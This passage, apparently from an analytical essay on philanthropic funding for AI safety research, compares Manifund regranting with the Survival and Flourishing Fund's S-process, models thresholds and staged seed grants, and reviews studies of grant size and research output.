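The new fund starts without a track record because the outgoing team thinks the old fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Giving What We Can likewise declines to apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*). If they are right, one small-grants programme's success is weak evidence of how another would do with different judges.

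### Manifund's regrantors

A Manifund regrantor can approve a grant without a committee, and the process can take only days, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that by June 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. In the latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Half of these were for about $6,500 or less, including one of $500 for a conference trip.

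The money was less scattered than the number of grants suggests. Regrantors often supported the same projects, and the eight largest recipients received about 55% of the total. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of very advanced AI, received $365,000 from five people, $200,000 of it from one. The other large recipients included a feature film and a fellowship for bloggers, which are not research agendas.

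Regrantors also influence each other. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, when Timaeus first applied in 2023, support from the regrantor Evan Hubinger led two others to add money. This helps a promising project raise money quickly. But if the six judges in the invented example followed the first to decide, they would find few of the good projects that a single judge would miss.

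Manifund's next cycle depends on fundraising. It hopes to raise between $2 million and $5 million, and *Who we'd like as regrantors* proposes a budget of $50,000 for each regrantor if Manifund reaches $2 million.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes larger grants, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds, some of which cover other subjects, such as climate change. A round takes six to eight months. The fund expected to announce its main recommendations in September 2026 and those for the themed rounds by the end of November.

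Applicants who cannot wait that long can get a speculation grant. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses a group of trusted people who can approve these grants, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. The grant also guarantees that the application will be evaluated in the full round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

The fund then uses the S-process, short for "simulation process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A panel of recommenders studies the applications. For each applicant, a recommender enters a marginal value function, which gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. In the software, the recommenders then take turns allocating a small sum, which was $1,000 in an early round. On each turn, the money goes to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most according to that recommender's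 functions.

The recommenders look at the simulated grants, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile the funder enters curves for the recommenders that show how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. The software combines the two sets of curves into a list of grants, and the funder can adjust the final amounts. If an applicant already has a speculation grant, the fund deducts it from the recommended sum.

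This procedure favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone mildly likes. Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disown it, and the fund marks these grants with an asterisk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, with two asterisks. The 2025 round also added an imaginary recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The round allocated $3.58 million of its $34.33 million total using these averaged curves, which gave projects with broad but moderate support some chance too.

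Lightcone Infrastructure plans to run a round every three months on its new platform, which uses a similar process. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), its founder expects the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due by 22 October.

### How an agenda with convex returns can lose out

In an early version of the S-process software, recommenders described each applicant's curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. The value of the next dollar could only fall as funding increased. The developers planned to allow other shapes, but only ones that kept this property. The fund did not specify in its 2023 and 2025 announcements which shapes the newer software accepts.

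Even if recommenders could enter a rising curve, the allocation rule would work against it. Suppose one recommender has $1 million to allocate in steps of $250,000. Agendas A and B have concave returns, and agenda C has convex returns:

| Agenda | Points from first $250,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

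The first $250,000 goes to A, where it adds 4 points. The next two steps go to A and B, one each, and add 3 points apiece. The last goes to either of them and adds 2, for a total of 12 points. C gets nothing because its first $250,000 would add only 1 point, but giving it the whole $1 million would have produced 20. If all the curves had been concave, the same rule would have found the best allocation.

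A recommender who noticed this could enter C's average, 5 points for every $250,000, instead of its true curve. C would then come first at every step and get all the money. This is the same method as Udell and Boyd's concave envelope, and it is safe only if the budget is large enough for C to reach that average. If the budget were $500,000, C would still receive all of it but would produce only 4 points, compared with 7 under the original rule.

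Budgets in the S-process may often be too small for this. In 2025 the 12 recommenders directed an average of about $2.6 million each across all their grants, and the largest total recommendation for any applicant was about $2 million. Few recommenders, if any, could have brought an agenda to the $10 million efficient scale in the earlier examples on their own.

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons list the order in which they would spend money, so one of them could put $1 million for agenda C first. But Habryka's explanation assumes falling returns, with an evaluator funding the best project until the next dollar would do as much good elsewhere. The amount each evaluator controls also changes as funders join and leave, so the money could run out partway through the $1 million.

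### What became of the grants

Manifund has published a list of its most successful regrants. Rob Long, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, received $7,200 for five weeks of research in 2023. A year later he founded the nonprofit Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia began with $2,500 and became a tool that DeepMind and Anthropic use to study what happens inside AI models. A $190,000 grant paid for most of the expert help behind the WMDP benchmark, a set of 3,600 questions that tests whether a model has knowledge that could help somebody make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

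Manifund's best-known success is the $143,000 grant that started Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been a stake in a startup, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting. But this figure reflects how much later funders were willing to invest, which is weaker evidence of success than a research result that changed how companies train AI.

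Timaeus might also have found money elsewhere. Its next $455,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, another programme with money from Tallinn. Without Manifund, the project might have started a few months later. But the work it had already done may have helped it win those grants.

Manifund picked its list of successes from about 200 projects but gives no count of failures, so we cannot tell whether one project in five did well or one in fifty. EA Funds says that many strong organisations received their first money from the Long-Term Future Fund, but does not estimate how many would have started without it.

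The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures allow a rough comparison of its quick decisions, called speculation grants, with the decisions reached after months of discussion. By the time it announced its 2025 recommendations, it had paid about $6.7 million in speculation grants to the organisations it recommended. About $0.59 million of this, or 9%, exceeded the amounts the recommenders and the funder finally settled on. The true share is probably higher, because the comparison appears to leave out organisations that received a speculation grant but no recommendation. The comparison is also between two sets of opinions, so it doesn't measure whether the research succeeded.

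### Topping up a growing group

Small grants can also top up an agenda that other funders have already brought close to its threshold, where the earlier calculations favoured them.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, has grown with money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as the nonprofit's main supporters in 2025. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical AI governance team, and train at least 20 fellows annually.

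The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI that year, about 3% of the total at most. Of this, $676,000 came from the imaginary average recommender, so FAR.AI had broad support across the panel. Only $200,000 was an outright grant. The other $719,000 was a matching pledge, which the fund pays only as FAR.AI raises money from other donors.

Most of the $30 million must therefore have come from much larger commitments. FAR.AI is a good example of several funders together bringing one group to scale, but not of many small grants adding up. FAR.AI says it wants several funders so that it can offer researchers long-term positions, stay independent and cope if one funder leaves. These are advantages of secure funding, but they do not establish that 30 researchers would produce more than twice as much as 15.

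Smaller groups rely more on small top-ups. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, appealed for help because its funding was due to end in June 2025. It raised $135,000 through Manifund, $115,000 of it from four regrantors. The money may have kept a useful programme running, but it seems unlikely to have taken the organisation past a threshold.

Lightcone Commons could help funders reach a threshold together by showing them, before they commit, how they would share a project's cost. If one funder would give up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

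Matching pledges are less suited to projects that need a minimum amount of money. They encourage other donors to give, but the fund pays its share even if the total falls short. Kickstarter's all-or-nothing rule avoids this problem by charging backers only if the project reaches its funding goal.

### Whether small first grants are enough

If every agenda had the S-shaped curve of the $30 million example, small grants would be almost worthless. Suppose the Long-Term Future Fund had given its 820 grants, totaling $35 million, to 820 different agendas with no other funding. Together they would have produced a value of about 0.015, where 1 is everything a single agenda could achieve. The same money divided among three or four agendas would have produced about 1.7, more than a hundred times as much.

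Many grantees join agendas that other people already fund, so their work does not start from zero. For projects that do, EA Funds argues that large grants to established organisations are possible only because somebody made the small grants that got those organisations started. It expects far more philanthropic money to reach AI safety soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it well. On this view, small grants are worth making even if they produce little research, because they give large funders more agendas to choose from.

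They can also reveal talented people. In 2023, regrantors gave Joseph Bloom $25,000, which paid for six months of independent research on the inner workings of AI models. He now leads UK AISI's work on model transparency. Joel Becker, who funded Rob Long, was little known as a grantmaker when he became a regrantor that year. He later joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and co-wrote some of its most discussed work.

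Several of Manifund's examples support this reply, but they also show how much it depends on larger funders. Timaeus and Eleos both needed much more money after their first grants. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when regrantors gave it $335,000. The WMDP benchmark is a clearer example of a small grant producing a finished result, since a PhD student and an undergraduate built it with $190,000.

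Small first grants look most useful when one or two people can produce something valuable within a few months, or when a larger funder is ready to keep funding the work. They are less useful for a research agenda that needs a large team or a lot of computing power before it can show results, since a $25,000 pilot may reveal little about whether the full project would work.

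## The case for deciding in stages when the threshold is unknown

A funder that does not know where an agenda's threshold lies can either choose grants that do well on average across the possible thresholds or spend part of the budget finding out. Choosing by the average sometimes favours spreading the budget across agendas, even when every agenda has a sharp threshold. Finding out is worth the money only if small grants reveal something about where the threshold lies.

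### How doubt changes the returns curve

Suppose an agenda produces nothing until its total funding reaches a threshold *T*, then produces a result worth 1, and gains nothing from further money. A funder that gives *x* million dollars without knowing *T* can expect a return of

1 × P(*T* ≤ *x*) + 0 × P(*T* > *x*) = P(*T* ≤ *x*)

The expected returns curve is therefore the cumulative distribution function of *T*, and its slope is the probability density of *T*. The curve is convex where the density rises and concave where it falls. If the density falls throughout the plausible range, the expected curve is concave there, even though the true curve is a single jump.

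Now imagine three funders, each with $30 million and thirty agendas. The first knows that every threshold is exactly $10 million. The second has a normal distribution with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $2 million, so it is about 95% sure that the threshold lies between $6 million and $14 million. The third has a log-uniform distribution between $1 million and $100 million, which means that each doubling within the range is equally likely to contain the threshold. Its median is also $10 million. The table gives the expected number of successes:

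| Agendas funded | Grant to each ($ million) | Known threshold | Normal | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 2.10 |
| 11 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the normal distribution, the curve is still S-shaped. Its efficient scale is about $12.9 million because a safety margin is worth funding, so the funder should support two agendas. Mild doubt about the threshold strengthens the case for concentrating.

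With the log-uniform distribution, the expected return on a grant of *x* million dollars is ln *x* / ln 100 for grants between $1 million and $100 million. The expected return per dollar peaks at *x* = *e*, or about $2.7 million, so the funder should support eleven agendas. Each has a 22% chance of success, which gives 2.4 expected successes in total, compared with 1.5 from three grants of $10 million.

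This result depends on the low end of the range, because for any wide log-uniform distribution the efficient scale is *e* times the lowest possible threshold, whatever the highest one is. If the range were $3 million to $33 million, with the same median, the best number of agendas would be four, which would be only slightly better than three (1.52 against 1.50). Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore a reason to spread funding only when the funder thinks some agendas might succeed on very little money.

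Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022), in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives*, study allocation problems in which the total is a sum of identical curves such as normal cumulative distributions. They were motivated by the drawing of US electoral districts, where such a curve predicts a district's chance of electing a Black representative from its share of Black voters. They prove that when the budget cannot bring everyone to the efficient scale, only three plans need comparing. Two plans divide the money equally, with the number of recipients set by dividing the budget by the efficient scale and rounding up or down. The third gives the largest permitted grant to as many recipients as possible and any remainder to one more. For the funder with the normal distribution, the budget divided by the efficient scale is 30/12.9, or about 2.3, so the candidates are two agendas,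 three, or (if a grant can be as large as $30 million) one.

The theorem requires a curve whose upper part mirrors its lower part, so it does not apply to the log-uniform curve. Equal grants to the funded agendas are still best under that curve, because it is concave above $1 million.

### What a failed grant implies

Cotton-Barratt thinks a funder should be as uncertain as the log-uniform distribution implies about many research questions, which he calls problems of unknown difficulty. He suggests that a problem qualifies if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty, though he allows for stricter or looser cutoffs. He also assumes a threshold below which nothing is solved.

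By that standard, the third funder knows too much, since it puts a 50% chance on the threshold being between $1 million and $10 million. A log-uniform distribution from $100,000 to $1 billion would qualify, and its median is still $10 million. Each $1 million grant would then have a 25% chance of success, so thirty of them would produce 7.5 expected successes, five times as many as three grants of $10 million.

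Cotton-Barratt warns that the model fails when part of the work has a predictable cost. If an agenda requires $5 million for staff and equipment before anyone can attempt the uncertain part, its threshold cannot be $100,000, and tiny grants lose most of their advantage.

The distributions also disagree about what to do after a failure. If a problem remains unsolved after *z* million dollars, and the log-uniform range ends at *y*, the chance of success from a small extra sum is about

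1 / [*z*(ln *y* − ln *z*)]

per million. For the third funder, an agenda that has spent $10 million without success has a 4% chance of succeeding with the next million. For the second funder, the same agenda has a 38% chance, because it must now be close. One funder should probably stop and the other should continue, on identical evidence.

This weakens the earlier advice to look for agendas that are just short of the funding they need. An agenda that has spent $9.5 million without success has a 16% chance of succeeding with another $500,000 under the normal distribution, and a 2% chance under the log-uniform one.

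An agenda may also fail however much money it gets. If the funder initially put the chance of this at 50%, the 38% falls to 13% and the 4% to just over 1%.

Cotton-Barratt considers a Pareto distribution for a funder that knows nothing about a problem's scale. Under this distribution, the chance of success from the next dollar is inversely proportional to the sum already spent. A reader commenting on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow that distribution. Cotton-Barratt hopes to estimate its shape from problems that people have solved. Such a sample would leave out the hardest problems, which nobody has solved, and so make thresholds look lower than they are.

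### Separate thresholds and a shared one

It also matters whether each agenda has its own threshold or all of them share a single unknown one. For a funder that makes all its grants at once, the expected number of successes is the same in both cases. Eleven grants of $2.7 million produce 2.4 successes on average. If the thresholds are independent, the funder will usually get between one and four successes. If the agendas share one threshold, the funder has a 22% chance of eleven successes and a 78% chance of none.

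When one success is enough, the best plan depends on whether the agendas' thresholds are independent or shared. With independent thresholds, the funder should support nine agendas, which gives a 93% chance of at least one success. With a shared threshold, it should put all $30 million into one agenda, for a 74% chance. Dividing the money among eleven would lower that chance to 22%.

A shared threshold also makes testing much more valuable. Suppose the funder can add money gradually and recognise success as soon as it happens. It funds one agenda until that agenda succeeds, which reveals the threshold for the others. If the first success comes at $5 million, the remaining $25 million pays for five more. Averaged over the third funder's distribution, this plan yields 5.9 successes, despite a 26% chance of spending the whole budget on one agenda that fails.

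If the thresholds are independent, the funder learns nothing about the other agendas when one succeeds. It can still save money by moving on as soon as an agenda succeeds, or after spending about $3.3 million on it without success. But it can average at most about 2.6 successes, only slightly more than the 2.4 it gets by making eleven grants at once.

Thresholds are more likely to be shared if they come from something the agendas have in common, such as the size of a productive team or the cost of automating research. They are more likely to be independent if they reflect the difficulty of each question. If alignment theory has a shared threshold, other funders may learn more from Resolution's $160 million than from a dozen small experiments, because a small experiment that failed would show only that the threshold was higher than the sum spent.

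### Testing several designs before choosing one

Military planners faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they had to choose a weapon design before knowing which would work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) recommended supporting several designs in the early, cheap stages of a programme. He thought the case for this was clearest when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

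Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants one new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force can test several prototypes at once and finish the best. Scherer adds the option of testing them one after another:

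| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Testing two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than testing only one, because the second test costs $10 million and often saves $50 million later. Testing them in sequence costs the least before counting delay, but it is better than testing both at once only if each month of delay costs less than about $500,000.

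A funder can also combine the two approaches. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success. If it has six periods, the cheapest schedule starts with 6 projects and, as long as none has succeeded, increases the number each period to 17 in the last. The schedule starts small because an early success makes later projects unnecessary. Moderate departures from the schedule add little to the cost.

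The atomic bomb programme shows why choosing early can be risky. US authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected in 1942 to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five methods' perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

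### Which project to test first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for testing projects one at a time when the funder will use only the best result. In his example, a company can develop two production processes. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7.

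Even so, the company should try omega first. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The company can skip alpha if omega succeeds and can still try it if omega fails.

Weitzman's general rule gives each project a reservation price, the certain payoff that would leave the funder indifferent between accepting it and paying for the test. His formula puts omega's at about 58.0 and alpha's at about 55.8. The funder should always test the untested project with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every untested project. A project's worst outcomes do not affect its place in the order, so long shots often come first.

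When all successes are equally valuable, the funder following the rule starts with the project that has the highest chance of success per dollar. For the funder with the log-uniform distribution and independent thresholds, that means grants of about $2.7 million. Making the eleven grants together costs $30 million and gives a 93% chance of at least one success. Making them one at a time and stopping at the first success gives the same chance but costs about $12 million on average.

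Researchers call this model Pandora's box problem, after the closed boxes in Weitzman's general version. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) describes a case in which a searcher who opened the safer box first would then open the riskier one whatever the first contained. The first result would therefore have no value in deciding whether to open the second box.

Weitzman notes that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. It leaves out correlated payoffs, parallel tests, deadlines, and the option to abandon a project halfway. A research funder faces all of these, so the rule is more useful for ranking first grants than as a full plan.

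### A seed round with and without a signal

A funder that knew the thresholds could solve more problems with the same effort. Cotton-Barratt imagines 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. A funder that knows nothing about their difficulty works on all of them equally, and solves 16 with 200 units of effort. If it knew how hard each one was, it could start with the easiest and solve 49. With 1,000 units, it would solve 58 without that knowledge and 80 with it.

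A funder can use a seed round to try to gain some of this knowledge. Suppose 30% of a funder's thirty agendas are sound. A sound agenda succeeds once it has received $10 million in total, and an unsound one never succeeds. If the funder cannot tell which agendas are sound, three grants of $10 million produce 0.9 successes on average.

Now suppose the funder can learn whether an agenda is sound by spending $1 million on it. The funder can seed twelve agendas for $12 million and give two of the sound ones another $9 million each. There is a 91% chance that at least two of the twelve are sound, and the plan yields 1.90 successes on average, more than twice as many as before. Regranting is used as a seed stage for larger funders in the hope of a similar gain.

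The gain shrinks if sound agendas need more money before they look any different from unsound ones:

| Spending needed before a sound agenda stands out ($ million) | Agendas in the best first round | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 |

In the last row, an agenda shows no results until it reaches its threshold, so staging has no advantage. After a seed round, a funder would have to pick two of the twelve agendas at random. It would average 0.60 successes, a third fewer than with three large grants from the start, because the money given to the other ten would be wasted.

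Even with an imperfect signal, the seed round pays for itself if it raises the share of sound agendas among the two that the funder scales up from 30% to more than 45%. Useful signs might include a method that works on a small problem, or a prediction that a later experiment confirms. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* likewise recommends parallel work when the early stages can substantially reduce uncertainty. An alignment theory that needs forty researchers may not meet this condition, because after $1 million it may have nothing to show that is comparable to a prototype aircraft's test flight.

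### When there is no second round

The seed grants in this example produce nothing by themselves, so the plan fails if the second round comes too late. If three large grants would finish in time, staging is better only if the second round has at least a 47% chance of doing so too. Funders who expect very capable AI within two or three years may reasonably put the chance lower. Even the fastest plan in Nelson's example, which tests five prototypes at once, takes about three and a half years.

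Under diminishing returns, a short deadline makes the next dollar worth more, because less work will be done by then. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a project on AI safety priorities that combines diminishing returns with forecasts of when AI will arrive. But if an agenda has a threshold it cannot reach before the deadline, the next dollar may be worth nothing.

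Researchers may also leave while they wait for a decision. The seed round can withstand many departures because it starts with more agendas than it needs. If half of the twelve teams broke up between rounds, the plan would still average 1.41 successes, and it would fall below 0.9 only if nearly three-quarters did. But this assumes that sound and unsound teams are equally likely to break up, and the strongest researchers have the most alternatives. Some would never apply, because few people would leave a permanent job for a one-year grant when only two teams in twelve will be renewed. There is little research on how much this matters. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) observe in *Designing Scientific Grants* that economists have paid limited attention to grant funding.

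Finally, staging requires the funder to stop supporting most of the agendas it seeded. If it divided the remaining $18 million equally among all twelve, each would have $2.5 million in total and none would reach the threshold. Stopping is hard even in programmes built around competition. The authorities took four of the five methods for making bomb material into production, though wartime urgency gave them good reason to.

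A belief in thresholds makes it even harder to stop funding a team, because a team with no results after $1 million can plausibly say that $1 million was too little. The funder can protect itself by announcing at the start how many second-round grants it will make, which forces it to compare the teams with each other. It would then fund the teams with the best evidence, but if no team has passed the point where sound work stands out, the choice will still be close to random.

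## Whether larger grants and groups produce more per dollar

If the case for concentrating is right, large grants should produce more per dollar than small ones, at least up to some size. Researchers have tested this with grant records from several countries, and most have found that output per dollar stays level or falls as grants grow. But nearly all of them studied individual researchers rather than whole agendas, and some of their estimates depend heavily on how they treated the data.

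### The power-law test

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether a funder gets more impact from a few big grants or many small ones. They assumed that a researcher's impact, *I*, depends on funding, *F*, through a power law:

*I* = *aF*ᵇ

The constants *a* and *b* come from the data. As grants grow, impact per dollar falls if *b* is below 1 (concave returns), rises if *b* is above 1 (convex returns), and stays the same if *b* is exactly 1. Splitting one grant into two equal ones multiplies total impact by 2¹⁻ᵇ, which is a gain of 41% if *b* is 0.5 and a loss of 29% if *b* is 1.5. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope *b*, log *I* = log *a* + *b* log *F*.

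Fortin and Currie applied this test to 374 researchers who won grants in 2002 from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. The grants cover running costs such as supplies, fieldwork and students' salaries. They compared four years of funding with the papers each researcher published from 2003 to 2006, and obtained these values of *b*:

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
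|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84* | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76* | 1.14* | 0.73* |
| Citations to the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79* | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from 1.

Seven of the twelve values are clearly below 1 and none is clearly above it. However, large grants could produce as many total citations per dollar as small ones in all three fields. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact between researchers.

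That variation is a reason to spread money if the funder cares most about the best result. The same money could support one researcher with twice the average grant or two researchers with average grants. The pair's best paper usually attracted more citations than the best paper of the researcher with the double grant, which had 14% fewer on average. That researcher's best paper could still be expected to attract 58% more citations than the best paper of one researcher with an average grant.

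Fortin and Currie also found that, on average, researchers did not publish more after their grants grew. This compares each researcher with their own earlier output, so differences in talent matter less.

Impact may be flat when funding is below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year and rise only above that. Among animal biologists above this apparent threshold, the value of *b* for papers is 0.98 rather than 0.40. A curve that is flat and then rises in proportion to funding is convex where it bends. However, Fortin and Currie located the threshold by eye and had too few researchers to confirm it. If it is real, almost any grant for a full-time project would exceed it.

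### Twelve thousand researchers in Quebec

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, ran the same kind of test on a much larger group. They matched grants to 12,720 academic researchers in Quebec between 1998 and 2012 with the papers those researchers published from 2000 to 2013. They ran the test on everyone and then without statistical outliers. The table gives *b* for the number of papers and for the number of papers among the 10% most cited in their speciality:

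| Field | Papers, everyone | Papers, without outliers | Top-cited papers, everyone | Top-cited papers, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Returns diminish steeply in every field when all researchers are included. In natural sciences and engineering, excluding the outliers (only about 2% of researchers) makes returns close to constant for papers and convex for top-cited papers.

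Neither the slope without outliers nor the slope from the full data is clearly right. The obvious outliers were researchers who produced little with a lot of money or a lot with very little. Both kinds flatten the line, so removing them steepens it whatever the true relationship is. In the full data, a fifth of the researchers had no grant. Zero has no logarithm, so the slope depends on which small number replaces it.

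Mongeon and colleagues also tested the average number of citations per paper, adjusted for speciality and year. They read a value of *b* below 1 as diminishing returns, but total citations are the number of papers multiplied by this average, so the *b* for papers and the *b* for average citations have to be added. In natural sciences and engineering, the sum is 0.62 with everyone included and about 1.8 without outliers. Whether the test favours small or large grants therefore depends on whether a few dozen people are included.

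The very largest grants look like poor value. The 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering received 40 times as much as their colleagues on average and published 5 times as many papers. In health, the 20 best-funded received 27 times as much and published 6 times as many. Many of them were older researchers with administrative jobs, including deans and heads of department, who may have put their names on proposals for work that others carried out. Mongeon and colleagues do not claim that the money caused the output at any level of funding.

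They also drew curves that could bend freely. Most rose quickly up to about C$50,000 a year and more slowly after that, and in natural sciences and engineering they began to fall at about C$300,000.

### What other studies of grant size found

Of the 92 papers that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed, 19 measured the relation between grant size and scientific performance. In 17 of these, larger grants were associated with worse performance, no difference, or smaller gains above some size. The other two found that better-funded researchers or papers did better, but did not test whether the gains shrank as funding increased.

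The count of 17 to 2 makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is, because returns on an S-shaped curve also diminish above some size. That size varied widely. At the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, laboratories gained little from funding above roughly $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and output fell above about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns to basic research diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million. One of the 17 studies compared heart and lung research grants with medians of $1.87 million and $1.03 million and found similar citation impact per million dollars, which suggests constant returns.

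Aagaard and colleagues also recorded evidence and arguments for concentration. Japanese teams that won large centre-of-excellence grants published more in four of eight fields. Large grants can give a group the stability to hire well and attempt risky work, and reviewing a few large grants takes less effort than reviewing many small ones. Hicks and Katz argue that funders spread money more evenly than researchers' output justifies. Bloch, Kladakis and Sørensen (2023), in *Size matters! On the implications of increasing the size of research grants*, list moving resources to top researchers among the main reasons for larger grants.

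However, in a South African scheme that gave leading researchers well-funded chairs, each extra paper cost about 22 times as much as a paper by equivalent researchers without chairs. A study of Scandinavian centres of excellence found that groups that were already highly successful gained less from the money than less recognised groups.

Which institutions get the money may matter as much as how much each recipient gets. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) reports that a 2018 study by Wahls found that less prestigious US institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar than prestigious ones and had 35% higher citation impact per dollar. This supports moving some money towards less prestigious institutions, but a funder could do that as easily with large grants as with small ones. Parhizkari and Ghiasi also found that total funding from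 Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council has grown since 2001 while the number of projects has fallen, especially after 2017, so average funding per project has risen.

The best grant size also differs between fields within one programme. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (Duan, 2022) examined physics, geography and management grants from China's main science foundation. It concluded that geography would benefit from larger grants and physics would not, while management projects needed more people rather than more money. A funder should therefore be wary of using an average across many fields to set grant sizes for one new agenda.

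### Choosing the right researchers

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) suggest in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* that funders could gain far more by choosing different people than by changing how concentrated the money is. They asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of funding. From the answers, Bertolotti and colleagues inferred how productive each professor expected to be. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a broad field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th.

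They then calculated how a planner who knew all this would share out the existing money and duties. Total output rose by about 160%, almost entirely from reallocating the money, yet the standard deviation of research budgets fell slightly, by 18%. In their model, the inequality in American science funding is roughly right, but the large budgets often go to the wrong people.

They regard the gains as upper bounds, since the estimates rest on hypothetical choices and researchers' beliefs about themselves. A real funder would also struggle to identify the researchers who should get more money under the model, because professional position, reported output and demographic details were poor predictors of who had too much or too little. The model also cannot show a threshold, because it assumes that a researcher who doubles both money and research time always doubles output.

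### Small grants and new topics in Japan

Citations may undervalue new ideas, which often take years to gain recognition. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) therefore counted "emerging keywords" in biomedical papers, meaning the 5% of subject terms whose use grew fastest in a given year. The study covered 182,810 Japanese grants that began between 1991 and 2013.

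Researchers with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords, but not in proportion to the money. Projects that received less than 5 million yen in total (about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar) used the most emerging keywords per yen. The same was true of keywords that became at least ten times as common within a decade. The schemes that did best per yen were small and did not require an outstanding record.

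However, Ohniwa and colleagues counted only papers by the lead researcher on each grant, which they acknowledge could bias the comparison. Large grants often pay for several groups, so the count leaves out much of what those grants produced. Counting keywords also gives a researcher who opens up a topic the same credit as one who joins while it is growing.

### Critical mass by discipline

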